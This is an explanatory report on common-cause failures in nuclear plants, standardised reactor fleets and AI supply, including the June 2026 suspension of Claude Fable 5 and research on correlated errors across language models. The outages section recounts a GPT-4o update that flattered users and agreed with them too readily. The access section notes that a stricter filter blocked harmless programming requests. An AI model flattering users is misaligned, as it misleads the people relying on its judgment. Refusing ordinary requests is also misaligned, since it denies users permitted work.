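Campbell's other main point is harder to answer. Research had found that the leading contributor to nuclear accidents and other plant events was mistaken requirements, meaning engineers had specified the wrong behaviour. As with dissimilar flight computers, two programs written to the same mistaken specification will both be wrong, even if they pass every test against it. Separately developed AI models may also share errors, for different reasons. Campbell recommended methods for finding unsafe behaviour in the whole system, and cited trials in which engineers used them to find defects that the usual analysis of diversity had missed. The trials support using these methods as well as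 diversity, but finding some known defects does not show how many others remain.

### The 2023 change

The NRC's staff accepted part of the industry's case. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let companies use risk assessments to justify leaving out a diverse automatic backup, even for the most important safety systems. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with some changes. Veil (2023) sent the new policy to the agency's reactor staff that July in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

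| | 1993 policy | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Realistic analysis of a shared fault during each accident | The same analysis, a risk assessment, or both |
| Fault that could disable a safety function | Diverse backup required | Diverse backup, unless other measures are adequate or the added risk is small |
| Manual controls | Independent and different from the main system | The same, unless another approach is equally safe |

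The staff had thought it impractical to relax the rule on manual controls, because operators would need them if a shared fault disabled the digital system. The commissioners kept the rule but allowed an equally safe alternative.

Dorman acknowledged that experience was still insufficient to estimate with confidence the probability that the software will fail. The staff therefore planned to accept bounding assessments, which are risk assessments that use a deliberately pessimistic value for that probability. For example, suppose a plant needs a certain digital system once in 1,000 years, and other equipment would prevent damage to the reactor core in 999 of 1,000 such cases. Even if the software failed every time, the core would be damaged only about once in a million years. If the plant needed the system every year, the same calculation would give core damage once in 1,000 years, and the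 company would have to address the fault.

Under this approach, a company can show that a failure would do little harm, but it cannot omit a backup for an important system just by claiming that careful programming makes failure very unlikely. This distinction seems sensible because the claim about harm depends on equipment that engineers can test more thoroughly than software.

NRC staff put the policy into practice in May 2024 with *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which tells reviewers how to assess applications. It warns that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, engineers cannot fully test digital systems or know all the ways they might fail. Every system of high safety significance needs a detailed assessment. A fault in the control room's cooling equipment deserves less attention than one in the protection system, because plant staff can control the temperature in other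 ways and shut the plant down if necessary. The guidance also covers shared faults that start equipment when it isn't needed. A backup that acts only when the main system stops would not prevent these faults.

### The cracks at Civaux and other French reactors

Corrosion is a slow kind of shared fault, but it caused far more disruption in France than the NRC's description of analog systems might suggest. In 2022 the operator EDF had 56 reactors in four main series, and the reactors within each series shared most of their design. The fleet consisted of 32 reactors of 900 megawatts, eight P4 and twelve later P'4 reactors of 1,300 megawatts each, and four N4 reactors of 1,450 megawatts each.

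On 21 October 2021 EDF told the regulator, ASN, that a ten-yearly inspection had found signs of defects in welds at Civaux 1, an N4 reactor. The welds were on the safety injection system, which pumps water containing boron into the reactor after a serious leak to cool the core and suppress the nuclear reaction. Laboratory tests found stress corrosion, which is cracking caused by mechanical stress and a corrosive environment together. According to ASN, engineers had not expected it there because they considered the pipes' stainless steel resistant to it.

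The inspectors had been looking for cracks from repeated heating and cooling. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) explains that their ultrasound method was less good at detecting stress corrosion, and that earlier inspections may have dismissed its signals as spurious. The search then widened:

1. In November 2021 EDF shut down Civaux 2 early to check it, and found similar signs.
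2. EDF also shut down the other two N4 reactors, at Chooz, because earlier inspections there had recorded signals that it had classified as spurious.
3. A scheduled inspection at Penly 1 found smaller cracks of the same type. Penly 1 belongs to the P'4 series, so the problem was not limited to the N4 design.
4. EDF re-examined old inspection results from all its reactors and brought forward checks at several. At one point in 2022, 12 reactors were shut because of the problem, including three of the 900-megawatt reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue*.
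5. In July 2022 ASN approved a plan that put the most vulnerable reactors first.

By then EDF had a better ultrasound method that could measure the depth of cracks. It had also cut out sections of pipe for laboratory study and carried out more than 112 such examinations in 2022. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* rates all 16 of the N4 and P'4 reactors as vulnerable and the other 40 as only slightly vulnerable or not at all.

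The main reason was the layout of the pipes. In some layouts, hot and cooler water settle in layers, so the pipe expands unevenly and puts extra stress on its welds. Reactors with the same layout have the same stress, so using a standard design repeated the problem across reactors.

But the design does not explain every crack. Simon (2024), in *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, a presentation by an ASN official, reports 972 weld inspections and 54 cracks deeper than 2 millimetres. The deepest stress corrosion cracks were all in welds repaired during construction. One at Penly 1 was 23 millimetres deep, in a type of pipe with walls 20 to 25 millimetres thick. Temperatures inside the pipes also varied between plants of the same design. Inspectors therefore could not clear a reactor just by checking another in its series, and ASN had EDF sample welds even on pipes that seemed low-risk.

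The checks continue to find problems. In September 2026 EDF extended an outage at Gravelines 5 by seven weeks, to 25 January 2027, after signs of corrosion, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by nuclear-news (*EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs*, 2026). In 2022 EDF had put the 900-megawatt series, which includes this reactor, in the less vulnerable group, though this may be a different form of corrosion.

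### The loss of output in 2022

At the start of September 2022, 32 of France's 56 reactors were out of service for maintenance or technical problems, the energy minister told a news conference (Euronews, 2022). Available capacity had been lowest on 28 August, at 21.7 gigawatts, with nearly 65% of the fleet offline, according to the *France 2022 Electricity Review* (2023) by RTE, the French grid operator.

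Corrosion was only part of the cause. The 16 vulnerable reactors make up about 35% of the fleet's capacity, so shutting all of them at once would not have taken 65% offline. The pandemic had also delayed maintenance, and EDF scheduled as much work as it could in summer so that the reactors would be ready for winter. The table combines RTE's output figures with figures from EDF, including those in its *2022 Management Report* (2023).

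| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output | 360.7 TWh | 279 TWh |
| Availability of EDF's reactors | 72.9% | 58.1% |
| France's net electricity trade | 44.3 TWh exported | 16.8 TWh imported |
| Average French spot price per MWh | €109 | €276 |
| EDF's net result | €5.1 billion profit | €17.9 billion loss |

France's nuclear output fell by 23% in 2022 to its lowest level since 1988, and the country became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980. Electricity prices more than doubled in France, as they did in Belgium and Italy, and gas prices explain much of the rise. The effect of the reactor outages is clearer in the price of electricity for delivery in 2023, which averaged €369 per megawatt-hour in France during 2022 and €253 in Belgium. EDF linked the French price partly to forecasts of low nuclear availability.

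France avoided blackouts because demand fell, gas-fired plants ran more, neighbouring countries sold it electricity and the autumn was unusually warm. A drought had cut hydroelectric output and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies, which reduced the country's margin. ASN had warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity to cope with a defect affecting several reactors. By 2023 France was a net exporter of electricity again, according to RTE's *2023 Electricity Review* (2024).

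### The benefits of a standard fleet

*Counting the cost of cracking*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, said the discovery showed the "mixed blessings" of building reactors in series. Building in series has benefits, but they are easy to overlook when a whole series is shut down.

One benefit of using the same design in many reactors is pooled experience, which EDF lists among the foundations of its approach to safety. If a design has a defect that shows up about once in 100 years of reactor operation, the chance of it appearing within ten years is roughly 10% in a single reactor and 70% in a series of twelve. Once it appears in one, the operator can look for it in the other eleven. After one scheduled inspection at Civaux, EDF knew which pipes to examine elsewhere. With 56 unrelated designs, engineers would have had much less idea where to look.

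Repair was also easier. EDF replaced pipework at ten reactors in 2022 and planned to do the same at the other six vulnerable ones in 2023. In the P'4 series, it decided to replace all the potentially affected safety injection pipes rather than check every weld and repair only those with cracks. EDF expected this "industrial approach" to make scheduling more efficient, since teams could repeat the same job at each reactor with the same procedures and similar parts.

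The outages alone do not prove that France should have built a more varied fleet. Such a fleet would have had more kinds of defect, each affecting fewer reactors, and its operator would have had less experience with each design. It would probably have avoided a year as bad as 2022, but it might have lost more output in ordinary years, and the operator might have taken longer to find dangerous faults.

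France's standardised fleet also included several series of reactors, so EDF could keep most of the 900-megawatt reactors in service while it dealt with the newer ones. If the 900-megawatt series had been the vulnerable one, shutting it down would have removed almost half of the fleet's capacity. A country can limit this risk by building several series, each large enough to provide useful experience but small enough to shut down without causing power shortages.

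### When diversity is worth requiring

The case for requiring diversity is strongest when a function must work immediately and could fail without warning. If a software flaw disables every channel of a protection system during an accident, engineers have no time to find and correct it, so a different backup must already be in place. Pooled experience helps less with a flaw that appears only under rare conditions. The NRC's rules keep the cost down by allowing a simple backup, or none where the failure would add little risk.

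A single design is easier to justify when a fault develops slowly, inspectors can detect it and the operator can stop using the equipment while repairing it. The French cracks met these conditions only partly, because inspectors had dismissed some of the early signals and EDF needed months to develop a better test. EDF could stop the reactors because other power stations and neighbouring countries could supply electricity. That reserve provides diversity outside the fleet, and it has to be larger if more reactors share a design. Without it, a regulator that finds a serious defect may have to choose between blackouts and letting suspect reactors run.

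EDF now plans six reactors of a new standard design, the EPR2, and possibly eight more. According to Simon, in early 2024 EDF could still apply most of the lessons from the cracks to this design, because it had not finished designing the pipes or signed contracts to make them. European regulators had recommended fewer welds, shorter stretches of pipe and better access for inspection. They also wanted operators to keep a record of every weld repair for as long as a plant runs, which would make it easier to find the welds most likely to crack.

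## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and dependence on AI suppliers

An airline or a nuclear operator has its own equipment and can keep using it until a regulator orders it to stop. Most organisations that use advanced AI send each request over the internet to computers that the AI supplier or a cloud company controls, and have no copy of the model, the trained program that produces the answers. The supplier can therefore withdraw a model from every customer within hours. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, did so in June 2026 after an order from the US government.

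### The launch and the order

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Customers could get Fable 5 the same day from Anthropic or through other companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

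At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

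Americans could still legally use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't show citizenship, and employees of many nationalities might share one business account. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone's access to both models. Amazon's cloud unit said that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

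### The two sides' reasons

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave a legal ground for the order but little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic later said the order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor because other available models had the same abilities.

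Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. The company, which had an obvious commercial interest in the matter, argued that applying the standard behind the directive to all its competitors would stop almost every new release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

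The order's legal basis was new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the technology or code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that at least some members thought the department lacked this power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

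On 18 June four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask about the legal basis, the evidence, who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

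Customers had no good way to predict how long the suspension would last, because the order applied "until further notice" and Fable 5's return depended on confidential talks between Anthropic and the government. By contrast, engineers can often estimate the repair time after an outage, and a bankrupt supplier may take months to close.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

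| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | General public | Selected organisations |
| 12 June | Export-control order | None | None |
| 26 June | Partial exemption | None | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | None | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | General public | Selected organisations |

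Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models could be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The next day, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 for its direct customers worldwide. It promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", so customers of those cloud companies may have waited longer.

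Anthropic had worked with the government on a stricter filter for requests related to cyber-attacks. It also promised the government earlier access to some future models, faster reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The new filter blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the system sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days therefore got back a slightly different product.

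### How much disruption the suspension caused

Fable 5 was on sale for three days and unavailable for about 18. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but this is the number who could use it and gives little indication of how many relied on it. Little actual harm has been documented. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, the customer with staff in Canada went to court, and the cybersecurity experts protested. Nobody appears to have published a count of businesses that had to stop work or an estimate of their losses.

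The model's short time on the market probably kept the harm small. Few organisations can rebuild an important process around a new model in three days, and most of those that had started could return to their previous model. A similar order against a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would have been much more disruptive.

The suspension is better evidence of how quickly customers can lose a model. It also shows the limits of using another model from the same supplier as a backup. Opus 4.8 remained available only because the order named two models and not the whole company. Late that month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Customers could still switch to older models from OpenAI and others, but two leading suppliers'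 newest models were restricted at the same time.

Switching to another model also takes work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their data restrictions, promises to clients and industry rules before sending work to a different model. A bank may need to repeat its tests, because an instruction that works well with one model can produce worse answers from another.

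### A dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had clashed with the government earlier in 2026. It refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

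This dispute threatened access for government agencies and some of their contractors, but other businesses and the public could still use Claude. Anthropic did not link the two events in its statements on the June order. Six months would give a dependent agency time to choose and test a replacement, while Fable 5's customers had hours at most.

### Outages, faulty updates and retirements

Users more often lose access to a model, or to the version they had tested, for ordinary reasons. On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were slow or returned errors for much of the day. OpenAI's incident report attributed the disruption to a routine update to the operating system on its rented servers, which disconnected many of the specialised chips that run its models.

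A faulty model can be harder to notice than an outage, because it keeps producing answers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began a rollback three days later. According to OpenAI, the automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. Similarly, CrowdStrike's checks had missed its faulty file because they never tried the rule on a real sensor. But CrowdStrike's customers could see that their computers had crashed, whereas a company that used an overly agreeable model to review business plans might have approved more bad ones without noticing.

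Developers who build products on a model can often choose a dated version that the supplier does not change. This protects them from bad updates until the supplier retires that version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after complaints. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

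| Event | Notice to users | Time until the service or model returned | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI outage, June 2025 | None | Most of a day | Another supplier |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None of the fault | About four days | Another model |
| GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, February 2026 | About two weeks | No planned return | Newer OpenAI models |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Hours at most | About 18 days | Older Claude models |

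A supplier can soften all but the first of these by keeping several old models running. But old models take up computing power that the supplier could use for newer ones, and a retired model can serve as a backup only if the supplier is willing to bring it back.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Researchers can also use outages to measure dependence, because users don't choose when they happen. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compared share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Volume fell during the outages, and it fell more for companies that had just published news. This is consistent with some investors using ChatGPT to interpret the news and waiting, or trading less, without it.

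Share prices also varied less during the outages, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Dealers usually widen that gap when they fear the other side knows more than they do, so a narrower gap fits a fall in trading by well-informed investors. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT already influenced the market and that some of its users did not switch to another tool straight away. It is weak evidence of harm, because a temporary fall in trading is much less serious than a failure to settle trades already made, and other investors may have traded more cheaply during the outages.

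### What UK financial firms reported in 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, has some of the best figures on how much one industry relies on outside AI. The survey was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), so some firms may have answered with the Fable 5 suspension in mind. The regulators heard from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed a longer, more detailed version, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

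The table combines DIGIT's figures with those from Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. High-materiality systems are the ones the firms rated as most important.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that used AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | Not given | 16% | 7% |
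| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | Not given | 35% | 53% |

The rise from 35% to 53% suggests that firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from others. The number of high-materiality systems also grew, even though their share of all systems fell, so the number supplied by third parties rose by more than half in two years. But the larger sample could account for much of that increase, because the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered only 118 firms and the 2026 survey covered two-thirds more. The regulators also warned that changes in the respondents and the questions limit comparisons between years.

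The percentages are also shares of systems, not firms. Ten firms reported 43% of the systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten systems or fewer. If those ten firms buy more or less from outside suppliers than the rest, the percentages are skewed towards their choices.

Firms knew much less about the systems they bought than about those they built. According to Wraight, 77% said they knew their own systems in depth, but only 24% said the same of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances, and more than half had trouble applying their usual model checks. A bank remains responsible for a system it buys, as ValuJet was for its contractors' maintenance, but that responsibility helps little if nobody at the bank understands how the system works.

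About 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. These answers are opinions rather than measurements of risk, but the firms that gave them also choose the suppliers, which fits the incentive problem in the ten-bank example.

The effect of a stoppage depends on the work the AI performs. In the longer survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Most used them to support decisions, and 46% had agents that could act within set rules. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as making payments or trades. If an agent that drafts reports stops, an employee can usually write them instead, though more slowly. This limits the damage for now, provided firms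 keep enough staff who can still do the work.

### The layers beneath an AI service

The survey's headline figures do not show how many of the third-party systems depend on the same company. This is hard to find out, partly because an AI product usually relies on several suppliers, most of which the customer never deals with.

| Layer | What it provides | Examples | Usual effect if the supplier stops |
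|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The product that staff or customers use | A legal research tool, a customer-service assistant | That product stops |
| Model | The trained program that produces the answers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Every product that needs the model stops or must switch |
| Cloud | Data centres, servers and storage | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Models and products hosted there stop |
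| Chips | The processors that run the model | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | Existing chips keep working, but suppliers can't easily add capacity |

Losing chip supplies would usually cause trouble more slowly than losing a cloud or a model, because chips already in use keep working if their maker stops operating. The cloud layer is highly concentrated, with the three largest providers accounting for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the 2026 survey. Like cloud market shares, this figure does not show how important each relationship is. In the 2024 survey, the top three made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, compared with 44% for models, so the choice of models was wider, at least then.

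Some companies supply several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, develops models and sells applications. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models as well as its own. A customer's dependence on one company may therefore be spread across different headings in the customer's list of contracts.

Buying the same model through another company doesn't remove the dependence on its developer. Anthropic sells its current Fable model directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The faster version offered through Microsoft runs on a service that Anthropic hosts, while Google's customers can choose one managed by either Anthropic or Google. Customers may therefore be unable to tell from the name on the contract whose computers process their requests.

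Suppose a bank buys a fraud-detection tool from one software company and a customer-service assistant from another. Its records show two suppliers. What the bank loses in a failure depends on the layers underneath, assuming that neither product has a backup:

| How the two products are built | If one cloud stops | If a government order withdraws one model |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on different clouds | One product stops | Both stop |
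| Different models on the same cloud | Both stop | One stops |
| Different models on different clouds | One stops | One stops |

The first arrangement would have worked well in the AWS outage of October 2025 but not in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every cloud. The bank in this example has only two products to check, but a large bank may have hundreds. If only three suppliers offer a suitable model, at least two of any four products must share a supplier.

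The bank may not know which model a product uses. Greenberg Traurig warned that a sales platform or programming tool could call Fable 5 without its user realising. Some products automatically adopt a supplier's latest model, so a company could have started depending on Fable 5 during its three days on sale without anyone deciding to. The firm advised customers to look for every direct and indirect connection, including names in the software that point to whichever model is current.

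Customers also need to know what a product does when its usual model is unavailable. Some products automatically switch to a second model, which is useful, but a bank with two products built on different models may find that both switch to the same backup. This shared dependence takes effect only after a failure.

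## Whether different AI models fail independently

A bank with a second AI supplier can keep working if the first withdraws its model. The second model can also catch the first one's mistakes, but only if the two get different cases wrong. Computer scientists tested whether human programmers make different mistakes from one another in the 1980s, and researchers have recently measured how far this is true of language models.

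### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program for the same job. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Dissimilar flight computers use a similar idea.

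In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

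Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. Knight and Leveson checked whether chance could explain this:

1. They estimated each program's probability of failure from its own record over the million inputs.
2. Assuming independence, they calculated the chance that no program would fail on a given input, and the chance that exactly one would.
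3. They subtracted both from 1 to get the chance that two or more would fail. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 coincident failures, according to the software engineering blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).
4. They divided the gap between the observed and expected counts by the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation, which was about 11. The result was 100.5. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

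About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more of the programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

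### The dispute over diverse software

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers' methods had been too casual. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, did test for independence and also rejected it.

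The same reply contains good evidence that diversity is useful. On average, a single program failed on 700 inputs in a million, while a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on only about one. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have been right to use three programs but would have greatly overestimated their safety. More testing can't easily settle whether an airliner's programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the high levels of reliability such software needs.

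*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 coincident failures would have been expected in a million inputs, but there were 429. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

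Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures of single programs, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting helped much less when programs made the same mistakes. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs failed on each of them.

### How often language models share a wrong answer

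*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of shared errors. It took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
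| Pairs' average rate of giving the same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten possible answers, while HELM's have four. It is probably too low a baseline in both cases, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones.

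Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models affected agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, two models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5. A bank that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

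These figures do not show how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters more when one is supposed to check the other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen, so a few of these errors may have been reasonable readings.

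Kohli converted the overlap into an effective number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

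The question format also affects how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 79 graduate-level science questions to a large group of models. Every question was answered correctly by at least one model when it was multiple-choice, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed the same ten. With only a few options, some model will often guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of models look safer than it is.

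*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### Evidence of useful diversity

Two studies found clearer benefits from using different models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of computer code and text written with one model. Two reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 57%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come partly from a better reviewer.

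Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that would make different mistakes. They measured how well two models' answers compressed together, on the theory that text produced in similar ways compresses better. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but a buyer can use the method without knowing how a supplier trained its model.

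A group of models also needs a good way to combine its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### Likely causes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious cause of shared errors. Developers collect much of their text from the same public web, so an error that is widespread there can reach all their models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four model families erred in the same directions on 300 writing systems, and pointed to this shared source. The finding fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the developers also use similar methods.

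*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) lists shared architectures, components and training objectives among the other explanations researchers have proposed. Kim and colleagues' results support the explanation based on shared architectures.

Some developers also train models on the output of other models, which could pass errors from one company's model to another's. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but they found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. Customers can't rule out hidden connections between models by comparing suppliers' names.

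Shared benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, could also lead models to make the same errors. If every developer fixes the errors these tests reveal, the remaining errors will tend to be those the tests miss. Knight and Leveson raised a similar possibility about software, that testing catches unusual faults and leaves the common ones. This might also help explain why more accurate models agree more on their errors, although the questions they still get wrong may just be hard for every model. None of these studies separates the causes well enough to show which matters most.

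### Two fraud screens

Suppose a bank runs every payment past two AI models and blocks it if either one suspects fraud. Each model misses 5% of fraudulent payments. If they err independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For two models with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their errors, the share that both miss is:

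*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. For small miss rates, *r* is almost equivalent to β in the beta-factor model of nuclear pumps. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between models' errors in accepting false ones. At that correlation, 1.4% of fraudulent payments get past both screens, nearly six times as many as if the screens failed independently.

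| Relationship between the two screens | Correlation | Missed by both, per 10,000 fraudulent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 25 |
| Different models (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.25 | 144 |
| Different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 225 |
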